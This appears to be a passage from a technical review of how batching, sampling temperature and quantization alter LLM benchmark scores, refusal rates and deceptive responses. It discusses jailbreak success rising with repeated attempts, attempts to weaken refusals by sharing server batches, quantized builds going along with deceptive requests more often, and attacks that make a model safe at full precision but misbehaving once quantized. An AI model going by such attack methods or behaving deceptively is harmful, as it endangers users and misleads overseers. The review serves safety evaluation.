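Qi and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another maths competition. They sampled 32 answers per question with limits of about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens:

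| Format | AMC, 8K limit | AIME, 8K limit | AMC, 32K limit | AIME, 32K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 50.4% | 22.6% | 62.4% | 29.9% |
| FP16 | 50.6% | 20.1% | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| FP32 | 51.5% | 22.3% | 62.4% | 28.4% |

The largest differences between formats, 2.5 points on AIME, may be due to chance, because the difference between two averages has a sampling error of up to 1.9 points even with 32 answers to each of 30 questions. Raising the token limit had a much larger effect, adding 6 to 13 points.

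Yuan and colleagues' sampled scores differed little between precisions. With 64 answers per AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 54.9 percent in BF16, 54.5 in FP16 and 54.4 in FP32. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, BF16 was about a point lower than FP32 on AIME and a point higher on MATH500.

They nevertheless conclude that BF16 evaluations may need substantially more sampled runs than FP32 ones for the same statistical confidence, because sampled scores usually varied less between configurations in FP32. But low variation between configurations does not make a score more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 11.46 percent in all six FP32 configurations with 16 answers per problem, and exactly 11.25 percent in all six with 64. This suggests that the FP32 runs used the same random seeds and drew the same samples in every configuration, in which case they all share the same sampling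 error. FP32 is useful for reproducing a run, but more questions and different seeds do more to improve the estimate.

Rounding noise still matters when an evaluator has only one greedy run, especially with long responses and a short test, and when two models have close scores. In Pape and colleagues' tests, the models ranked in the same order as in the reference library for 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was GPQA on the LMDeploy engine, where two models 2.5 points apart in the reference run switched places.

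Repeated sampling helps most in comparisons between two models on the same questions. Much of the variation in difficulty between questions cancels out, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the remaining data noise is typically smaller than the prediction noise.

### Larger models and long agent runs

Measurements on larger models usually repeat a whole run, so they show the total variation without separating out the part that comes from rounding. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports one of the more direct checks. With ordinary kernels, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B reproduced only 1 of 50 long answers token for token, and 41 got the same verdict as before. These answers had all hit a length limit, so they were probably more fragile than average. With batch-invariant kernels, Llama-3.1-70B reproduced 50 of 50 answers.

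Agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools, have more opportunities to diverge. A changed token can lead to a different command, whose output becomes part of the model's input. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, using two sets of agent software and two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times, and for each combination the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6 points apart. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

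Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) did not make the agents' scores steadier. With one set of agent software, the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's score was 0.7 points at the recommended temperature and 1.2 at zero. Some of the variation at zero may come from the tools or timing rather than rounding. Greedy decoding also cut the score of another model, DeepSWE-Preview, from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, so an evaluator who chooses it for repeatability may measure a much weaker agent than the one people use.

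More recent agents vary by similar amounts. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents tried to make programs run faster. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds, and their ranking changed little. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks, and the model scored 90.8 percent with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, less than one task is worth. It fully solved 42 tasks in every run, 6 in none, and 2 in only some. A strong model's score can thus be stable even if its actions differ from run to run, because few tasks are near the limit of its ability.

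## Changes in refusal caused by batching and sampling

A model may refuse a harmful request when the server processes it alone but comply when the server batches it with other requests. This appears to be rare with greedy decoding, and sampling at higher temperatures changes refusals far more often. The evidence comes almost entirely from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

### A first result that shrank

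*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper that combines four studies, provides the most direct tests. The first study used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, in FP16 with greedy decoding. Each model answered the same prompts alone and in batches of 2 to 32, and an automatic scorer labelled the responses. Multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning served as a control, since batching might make all answers equally unstable. Labels changed in 0.51 percent of comparisons for safety prompts and 0.14 percent for control questions, so batching seemed almost four times as likely to change a safety result as a control result.

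That difference disappears once false flips are excluded. A reviewer read 63 flagged cases and found a real change in behaviour in only 17, or 27 percent. Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16 percent comes from multiplying an earlier estimate of 0.6 percent by that share. Starting from 0.51 percent instead gives 0.14 percent, the same as the capability rate. Nobody reviewed the capability flips this way, but a scorer is less likely to misread a multiple-choice letter than a refusal.

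Most of the false flips were refusals worded differently, which the scorer missed because it searched for set phrases such as "I can't". In an example from the appendices to *Conclusive Report 138-143*, both responses refused, but the scorer missed one refusal because it began with some facts about the topic. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), which documents the first study in more detail, reports that the scorer recognized "can't" only with a straight apostrophe. One prompt produced five false flips because the model had used a curly one.

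Scoring errors distort a count of flips more than an ordinary refusal rate. If batching rewords 100 of 1,000 refusals and the scorer misclassifies 4 percent of the new wordings, it reports four false flips. A true flip rate of 0.16 percent would produce only one or two real ones. The hand review could remove false flips but couldn't find real ones the scorer missed, so the corrected rate may be somewhat too low.

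The definition of "safety" also inflated the first result. *Technical Report 138 v2* reports a rerun on 187 prompts per model, chosen because their labels had flipped before or seemed close to flipping. Safety labels changed in 1.68 percent of comparisons and capability labels in 0.42 percent, again a ratio of four to one. The table lists these flips by task, with counts calculated from the published rates.

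| Task | What it tests | Comparisons | Flips | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 390 | 12 | 3.1% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 390 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Jailbreak prompts | Refusal | 435 | 5 | 1.1% |
| AdvBench | Refusal | 390 | 0 | 0% |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 600 | 5 | 0.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Reasoning | 600 | 0 | 0% |

Only 5 of the 27 safety flips involved refusal. The two refusal tasks together had a flip rate of 0.6 percent, close to the 0.4 percent for the two capability tasks. The technical report counts TruthfulQA as a safety task, but the workshop paper's appendix lists it under capability. Counting it as capability makes the safety and capability flip rates almost equal, at 1.2 and 1.1 percent.

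Even before the hand review, the flips barely changed the overall share of harmful prompts that the models complied with. In the first study, that share rose from 36.5 percent without batching to 36.8 percent with it. In a separate check that sent the prompts to the engine as a single list, it fell from 25.7 to 25.4 percent.

### Fifteen models

Kadadekar's second study repeated the batch-size test on more models, in two stages. The figures come from Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), one of the reports on which the workshop paper is based.

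| Models | Safety flips | Capability flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Eight more | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

There was no general excess of safety flips. The first seven models showed a mild excess, the next eight showed the opposite, and the two results nearly cancelled out. The combined figures exclude three larger models that were also tested, with 7 to 15 billion parameters.

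Flip rates differed more between models than between safety and capability. Safety flip rates ranged from zero for TinyLlama-1.1B to 2.39 percent for Phi-2. These rates come from the phrase-matching scorer and were not checked by hand. If 73 percent of the flips were false, as in the first study, Phi-2's rate would be about 0.65 percent, but the share of false flips may vary by model. A low rate may also reflect how rarely a model refuses. SmolLM2-1.7B refused only 25 prompts when each was run alone, so it had few refusals that batching could remove.

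An early version of the report found that flip rates depended on how developers had trained the model to be safe. That analysis included four models trained with RL from human feedback but only one for each of the three other methods, so it could not tell whether a difference came from the method or from the particular model. With at least three models per method, the average flip rates were within 0.28 points of each other and there was no significant link ($p = 0.942$). Fifteen models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

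The share of responses whose text changed under batching was a much better predictor of the safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.909. Some correlation is inevitable, because under a fixed scorer a label can change only if the text does, and each rewording is another chance for a scoring error. The measure is still useful because comparing texts takes little compute and needs no judge. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) suggests closer monitoring when more than 15 percent of texts change, which corresponds to a safety flip rate above 1 percent in these models. Nobody has yet tested that threshold on other models.

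### Requests that share a batch

On a public server, an attacker could submit many jailbreak prompts to try to weaken the model's refusals to other users. Kadadekar's third study tested this with the three models from the first. Each of 468 safety prompts ran alone or alongside seven others, which were harmless requests, jailbreaks, a mix of the two, or prompts the model should refuse. According to Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026), the score for safe responses changed by at most 1.06 points, and no difference between conditions was statistically significant.

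This fits with how batching works in a dense FP16 model. Other requests in the batch can change the order in which a request's values are added, but their content does not enter the sums. Batching a request with jailbreaks should therefore do no more harm than batching it with harmless text of the same length. The exceptions are designs in which requests compete for the same experts or share an FP8 scale, and the study did not include any.

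The test was too weak to rule out a moderate effect. It could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 points or more, and engine records confirmed that the intended requests had run together in just 22.1 percent of the cases checked. In the worst case, where the other 77.9 percent all ran alone, the measured effect would have been less than a quarter of the true one, so a true effect of up to about 21 points could have gone undetected.

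The few labels that changed mostly became less safe. In the three conditions with harmless, jailbreak or mixed neighbours, 28 of 31 changes were in that direction. Banterhearts Research Lab withdrew an earlier version of the report because it had presented the result as a clean null result and left out this pattern. The pattern is weaker evidence than the count suggests, though, because every condition was compared with the same solo responses. One unusually safe solo response can therefore add three changes to the count, one in each condition.

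### The same cases with batch-invariant kernels

In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested whether the order of addition was the cause by taking 55 cases from the first study in which batching had changed a label and rerunning them on an H100, a data-centre GPU. With vLLM's standard kernels, the text changed in 25 cases and the label in 22, while neither changed in any case with the batch-invariant mode.

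This is strong evidence that batch-dependent kernels caused these flips. It doesn't show how common flips are, because every case was chosen for having flipped before. The test also covered only one engine version and the same three small models.

The first study ran on a laptop RTX 4080 GPU, and most of its flips (33) did not recur on the H100, even with standard kernels. Of the 22 that did, only 15 went in the original direction. A list of prompts that flip on one system is therefore a poor guide to which will flip on another, although the software may have changed along with the GPU.

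Kadadekar's studies also disagree on whether batching makes models more or less safe:

| Test | Flips towards less safe | Flips towards safer |
|---|---|---|
| First study, after the apostrophe fix | 26 | 18 |
| Rerun on selected prompts | 16 | 6 |
| 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Shared batches, three conditions | 28 | 3 |

The 26-to-18 split could easily be due to chance. The other splits are more lopsided, but they depend on which models and prompts were included, and one prompt can contribute several flips in each test. They also mix refusals with answers about truthfulness and bias. These results are not a good basis for predicting the direction of flips in a new model.

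All four studies have the same author, and a single reviewer checked the flips in one of them. The kernel test provides good support for the finding that batching can change a refusal. The 0.16 percent figure is a rough estimate for three small models and needs independent replication.

### Repeated greedy runs of larger models

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) independently found higher rates in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on disguised requests, such as ones with Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic lookalikes. When a greedy run was repeated, only 12 to 58 percent of responses had exactly the same text, and 1.0 to 4.3 percent of refusal labels changed.

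The changes in individual labels nearly cancelled out. In nine repeated tests of 100 harmful requests each, on versions of one model, Tülu 3, the refusal rate moved by at most 2 percentage points. The effect would be smaller in a larger test. If 4 percent of 1,000 labels flipped in random directions, the net change would typically be about six prompts, or 0.6 points. Flips at this rate matter for a claim about a particular prompt but hardly affect the overall refusal rate.

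Several factors could explain why these models were less stable than Kadadekar's, whose texts stayed identical in about 90 percent of comparisons in the rerun. Responses could be up to 512 tokens long instead of 256. The models ran in BF16, the format in which their developers released them, while Kadadekar used the more precise FP16. The labels came from GPT-5 mini, a language model accessed over the internet, which may not always give the same label to the same text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to changes in the batches, but they did not repeat the test with batch-invariant kernels.

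### Changing the seed and the temperature

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how refusal varies under deliberate randomness in sampling. Four models each gave 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses.

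The table shows the share of prompts with more than one label among the five responses at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a label is more likely to change across five runs than across two. If one of five responses has a different label, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and if two do, 6 disagree. Together with Larsen's figures for how often responses matched the majority, this implies that two greedy runs would differ on about 2 to 6 percent of prompts, which overlaps with what Zhang, Xu and colleagues found. At temperature 1, two runs would differ on about 6 to 12 percent. Sampling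 caused almost five times as many changes as greedy decoding for Llama, but less than twice as many for Qwen 3.

The seed should have no effect at temperature zero, so Larsen suspects that rounding causes the differences between seeds. For Llama, 73 percent of prompts had identical responses across seeds, but for Qwen 2.5 only 18 percent did. When Llama's responses were identical, the judge changed its label in only 0.2 percent of cases. Larsen concludes that the flips at temperature zero are real changes in the model's behavior, not judge noise, but this check only shows that the judge is consistent on identical texts. It could still label two wordings of the same refusal differently, as Kadadekar's scorer did.

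Larsen's other checks suggest that labelling accounts for a good part of the instability. For Llama and Qwen 2.5, counting only responses on which two judges agreed lowered the share of prompts with more than one label from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Some of the excluded responses may have been borderline cases, so the drop is an upper limit on the judges' contribution. Across all four models, counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the share from 24.9 to 11.4 percent, while counting it as full compliance lowered it to 17.8 percent, so many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance.

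The consistency of responses also depended on the type of request. For 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, but this was true of none of the 15 self-harm requests. A benchmark with many copyright requests will look unstable even if the model refuses dangerous requests consistently.

Despite the greater variation at temperature 1, Llama complied least often there, in 3.0 percent of its responses, perhaps because some were too incoherent to be harmful. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt. At temperature 1, a single response matched the majority of the five on 94.2 percent of prompts, and three responses matched it on 97.2 percent. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because the responses being tested also counted toward the majority.

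### Attack success over repeated attempts

A majority vote hides rare failures, which are often what a safety evaluator wants to find. If a prompt succeeds with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $q$ = 5 percent, the chance of at least one success is 5 percent for one attempt and 64 percent for 20. An attacker can therefore raise the success rate of any jailbreak that sometimes works by repeating it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues for this reason that attack success rates based on different numbers of attempts measure different things.

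Repeating a request also gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged harmful requests at a standard sampling temperature. A check for refusal phrases counted at least one success for 100 percent of the requests. A language model that judged the content of the answers counted one for 50 percent, and an informal manual review counted one for 42 percent. The phrase check counted incoherent or useless answers as successes, and after enough attempts almost every prompt had produced such an answer. Even by the lower figures, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request.

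Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get a first compliant response. This estimate covers only the 454 of 3,504 prompt-model combinations in which the model complied at least once. A median of two means that in half of these combinations the model complied in at least half of its responses, so the estimate is of little use for judging rare failures.

Few studies repeat a whole jailbreak test and report how much the results vary. Pape and colleagues did so with greedy decoding and one request at a time. In vLLM, the attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 51.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 2.0 percent in every run. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting both the average success rate and the share of prompts on which at least one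 version of an attack succeeds. These numbers would also be useful for repeated runs of one attack.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a defence that starts each response with greedy decoding and returns it if it begins like a known refusal. Otherwise, the method discards the start and samples at the higher temperature. This should stop random sampling from overturning a greedy refusal, but rounding can still change the greedy start when the top tokens have nearly equal scores.

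### Missing tests on other GPUs and frontier models

No published study appears to have tested whether a model refuses the same prompts on different types of GPU. Pape and colleagues came close with a jailbreak test in which the attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 points between inference engines on one GPU type. Some of that variation may come from the hidden prompt and sampling settings that distorted their maths scores, rather than from rounding. They repeated their maths test on a second GPU type, but not the jailbreak test.

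Other comparisons across GPUs measure only capability. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), the standard deviation of Qwen3-14B's scores on school maths rose from 0.64 points on one GPU type to 0.88 on a mixture of types, and on a science test it rose from 5.43 to 6.81. Refusals could behave differently, because the first few words usually determine whether a model refuses, while a maths answer can go wrong at any step.

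The experiments described here also did not include frontier models, and they measured only refusal, truthfulness and bias. None measured deception or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Rounding may also affect larger models, since its effect on token probabilities hardly depended on model size in the tests by Fu and colleagues, which went up to 12 billion parameters. Frontier models could differ in how often they come close to a tie between refusing and complying, but nobody has published that measurement. Deception and reward hacking often appear in long agent tasks, where one changed token can alter every later step, so the low flip rates for short refusals may not apply to them.

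## Changes in refusal and deception caused by quantization

Quantization can shift a refusal rate in one direction because a 4-bit build applies the same rounding errors to every response, whereas flips in refusal caused by batching largely cancel out. In RL, the trainer can partly correct for a quantized sampler, but a quantized build released to users gets no such correction. The direction of the shift varies across audits. Some 4-bit builds refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original model, many refuse about as many, and some refuse more.

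### Rounding a group of weights

Many 4-bit formats store each weight as one of 16 evenly spaced values. The quantizer splits the weights into groups, often of 32, 64 or 128, and gives each group its own lowest value and step size. Suppose a group consists of the weights −0.030, −0.011, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.045. They span 0.075, which 16 values divide into 15 steps of 0.005. The weights round to −0.030, −0.010, 0.005, 0.010 and 0.045, with errors of 0, +0.001, +0.001, −0.002 and 0.

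An 8-bit format has 256 values, which makes the step 17 times smaller than in a 4-bit format. One unusually large weight makes the step larger for the whole group. If the last weight were 0.120, the step would double to 0.010. Smaller groups limit this damage but take more memory. If the lowest value and the step are each stored in 16 bits, a 4-bit format needs 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 with groups of 32.

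Two quantized builds of a model can be the same size but contain very different errors, depending on the quantization method. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest available value. AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used alternatives, use sample text to choose the values. Q4_K_M, a popular format for the llama.cpp engine, uses a different scheme.

### How many labels change when nothing shifts

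*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares quantized builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their BF16 originals. Each build and its original answered the same prompts with greedy decoding. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded the tests in a private repository rather than a public registry.

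Kaya tested the model in two settings. In the forced start, Kaya inserted the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue, which tests how easily refusal breaks down. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote each reply from the beginning. A language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which build had produced each reply.

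The 8-bit builds served as a null, a change that should have no effect on the refusal rate. They gave almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the originals did. Even so, only 7 to 35 percent of their forced-start replies matched the original's token for token:

| Model | Labels changed, 8-bit | Net shift, 8-bit | Labels changed, 4-bit | Net shift, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
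| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

A positive shift means more harmful replies. None of the 8-bit shifts was significant. Rerunning the BF16 weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B reproduced all 100 replies that Kaya checked for each model, so the small changes to the weights, not the software, caused the labels to flip. Llama's 4-bit build flipped 104 labels, 52 in each direction. Two sampled runs of the original Llama disagreed about as often, on 18.9 percent of prompts, so a list of flipped prompts is not evidence that quantization has weakened a model's refusals.

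### Two shifts in opposite directions

In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent with 4-bit quantization. Of the 101 labels that changed, 68 became harmful and 33 became harmless, a difference of 35. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10.

The hand labels give an increase of 19.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 33. This estimate is fragile because most of it comes from a handful of pairs. Kaya labelled every pair on which the judge's verdicts differed, but those pairs contribute only about 4 of the 19 points. The rest comes from 50 pairs drawn at random from the other 461. Where the judge had found neither reply harmful, each labelled pair represents about 16 prompts. The hand labels are therefore better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size. They also suggest that the judge missed many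 replies that were starting to comply when they reached the 128-token limit.

Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way in the free start, where its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0 percent to 34.8 percent at 4 bits. 54 prompts stopped working and 13 started to work. At 8 bits, compliance fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of unsafe requests, 4-bit compliance fell by 5.0 points.

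The 4-bit Llama did not get better at recognizing harm. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2 percent, compared with 9.5 percent before quantization), though Kaya had not planned that comparison. It refused ordinary harmless requests about as often as before.

Each shift appeared in only one of the two settings. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance in the free start fell by 2.3 points, which is within chance. Llama's drop disappeared when Kaya began the replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", so it seems to depend on how the model opens its own reply. Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either setting after correction for multiple tests. It had complied 10 points more often on 200 development prompts but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 held-out ones, so an audit that used only the development set would have reported a large effect.

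### Bits and text quality are poor predictors

Developers often check a quantized build by measuring how well it predicts ordinary text. Kaya measured this on the original model's harmless replies. The table shows the loss as a drop in the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token, alongside the change in harmful compliance.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, drop in probability | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, drop in probability | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
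|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | 0% | +0.7 | 0% | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.5 | 13% | +6.2 | 4% | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | 8% | +4.8 | 3% | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | build failed | – | 4% | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 23% | −0.7 | 7% | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | not comparable | −1.2 | not comparable | +2.5 |

Larger losses in prediction quality did not always come with larger shifts in behaviour. MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions most but did not change its forced-start behaviour. At 4 bits, Llama's predictions degraded much less than Qwen2.5-3B's, but its behaviour shifted more. Using more bits did not always prevent a shift either. Reducing the group size from 64 to 32 raised the default format to 5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_K_M, but Qwen2.5-3B still became 4.1 points more harmful. Q4_K_M changed 12 to 16 percent of the labels but did not shift either model's overall behaviour.

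### Testing whether the particular errors matter

Quantizing a model to 4 bits might change its refusal behavior because of the specific rounding errors, or because any change to the weights of the same size would have that effect. To find out which, Kaya calculated the error matrix $E$, the rounded weights minus the original ones, and built models with other errors of the same size. The second column of the table shows each change applied to the five example weights, in thousandths.

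| Error added to the weights | Example | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 0, +1, +1, −2, 0 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | 0, +0.5, +0.5, −1, 0 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | 0, +2, +2, −4, 0 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Sign-flipped | 0, −1, −1, +2, 0 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +1, 0, −2, 0, +1 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
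| Gaussian noise, three versions | +1.2, −0.5, +1.5, +0.9, −1.1 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The size of the disturbance alone does not appear to explain why Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful. The shuffled and Gaussian builds had disturbances of the same size, but their average shift was only +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. Scaling the actual quantization error changed behaviour almost in proportion.

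The sign-flipped build separates the part of a shift that depends on the direction of the error from the part that any error of that size and pattern would cause. If $S(E)$ is the shift caused by error $E$, then

$$S(E) = \underbrace{\frac{S(E)-S(-E)}{2}}_{\text{reverses with the error}} + \underbrace{\frac{S(E)+S(-E)}{2}}_{\text{does not reverse}}$$

Most of each shift reverses when the sign of the quantization error is flipped. For Llama, the part that reverses is −7.0 points and the part that does not is −3.3. For Qwen2.5-3B, they are +4.6 and +1.6. Individually, the sign-flipped builds did not differ significantly from the originals, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit build.

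These controls tie each shift to one particular set of rounding errors, but they do not show that rounding errors in general affect refusal more than random errors do. One Gaussian build made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, and one shuffled build made it 7.3 points less compliant. The real build's shift is less than two standard deviations from the average of the six random builds. A 4-bit build may be one draw from a wide range of possible disturbances, in which case it would be hard to predict without testing whether it makes the model more or less compliant.

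A text-quality check can also miss changes in jailbreak compliance. The half-size error lowered the typical token probability of Llama's build by only 0.5 percent, but the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

Kaya also looked for a cause inside the models. In many chat models, one direction in the activations largely controls refusal, and pushing the activations along it makes the model refuse. The real error shifted both models along this direction as their behaviour would suggest. But several builds whose behaviour had not changed shifted in the same way, so measuring this shift cannot replace a refusal test.

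### Deceptive and harmful responses from Qwen3-4B

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested deception as well as refusal in Qwen3-4B, using BF16 and three quantized builds. Each benchmark had 300 prompts, and a language model judged the responses. The deception benchmark, DeceptionBench, measures how readily a model goes along with deceptive requests, not whether it deceives users on its own initiative.

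| Build | Deceptive responses | Harmful requests fulfilled | Explicit instructions followed | Everyday requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 42.7% | 14.7% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| INT8 | 47.0% | 13.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 45.3% | 11.0% | 77.7% | 62.3% |
| INT4 | 53.7% | 19.0% | 82.3% | 57.7% |

At INT4, deceptive responses rose from 128 to 161 of 300, and the number of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 44 to 57. Agnihotri and colleagues calculated no confidence intervals. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives 95 percent intervals of about +3 to +19 percentage points for deception and −2 to +10 for harmful fulfilment. On that basis, only the rise in deception exceeds sampling error.

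However, both builds answered the same prompts, so a paired test could be more sensitive. Its result depends on how many labels flipped. If 24 labels flipped on harmful requests, the 8 percent rate Kaya found for a 4-bit Qwen3-4B build, the net change of 13 would be 2.7 standard errors. If 50 flipped, it would be 1.8. For deception, the net change is 33, which would be 2.7 standard errors even if half of all the labels had flipped. But the deception change is the largest of the 12 in the table and comes from a single run with one judge, so a repeat would probably find a smaller one.

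Other measurements make a small rise in harmful compliance more plausible. Using a different judge, Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B fulfilled 35.9 percent of 426 SORRY-Bench prompts in BF16 and 44.1 percent at INT4. The 300 prompts came from the same benchmark, so the two results are not fully independent. Kaya's own 4-bit build fulfilled 3.8 percentage points more of the SORRY-Bench prompts than the original model, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.0. But in Agnihotri and colleagues' test, AWQ, another 4-bit format, lowered the fulfillment rate by 3.7 points.

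The cause of the rise in deception is less clear. The INT4 build still followed explicit instructions, so its output was still coherent. But its completion rate on everyday requests was 8 points lower, and a model that handles vague or subtle prompts less well might give more deceptive answers even if quantization did not specifically weaken its safeguards.

### When broken text counts as compliance

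The smaller Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6 percent of 450 harmful requests at INT4, up from 56.7 percent in BF16. This increase may not reflect only a loss of safeguards, because the model's general ability also collapsed. It solved 9 percent of a set of programming problems, down from 41 percent, and its answers were often repetitive, including a reply to a request for an insult that kept returning to the word "insinuating".

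Agnihotri and colleagues marked a response as incoherent if more than 30 percent of its three-word sequences were repeats. With INT4 quantization, the share of incoherent responses rose from 3 percent (14 responses) to 42 percent (189 responses). That left 261 coherent INT4 responses, but the judge counted 349 as fulfilling the request, so at least 88 of those 349 were incoherent.

By the same counts, the BF16 model gave at least 241 coherent responses that complied with harmful requests, and the INT4 build gave at most 261. Coherent harmful compliance therefore rose by at most 20 responses and may have fallen a lot, so most of the 21-point rise comes from how the judge scored broken text. Some repetitive answers may still contain harmful content, but a damaged model's safety score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports coherence.

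### Why larger audits disagree

Audits covering more models have produced conflicting results on ordinary quantization. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every technique it tested made models less safe. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. The clearest harm was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before quantization and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Raising the temperature was a larger problem in the same tests because it made verdicts on individual prompts much less stable, even where the average success rate changed little.

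Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 12 points while text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The largest drop was 68 points, for a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B. Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in six models, as judged by a language model. Kadadekar and Kaya agree that Q4_K_M is stable.

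Kadadekar and Kaya report conflicting results for other builds of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 21 to 23 points less than the original. In Kaya's tests, AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ made the model comply 5.2 points less. They used different builds, and Kadadekar tested refusal with plain harmful requests while Kaya used jailbreaks. Kaya's controls suggest that different builds alone could produce part of the disagreement, since each has its own rounding errors. The difference in prompts also matters, because Kaya's own results changed with the setting.

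No quantization method has been consistently safest across models, so a safety audit of one model may not show which method is safest for another. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama 3.1 8B but the least safe for Mistral 7B. AWQ was the safest for Mistral but lowered Llama's safety.

The audits disagree partly because they set out to measure different things. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrecisionDiff, a tool that searches for prompts to which a model responds differently at two precisions. Such a search can show that these differences exist, but the number it finds is not an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use. All these audits also assume that nobody has tampered with the model, but researchers have shown that an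 attacker can exploit rounding so that a model behaves safely at full precision and misbehaves once quantized.

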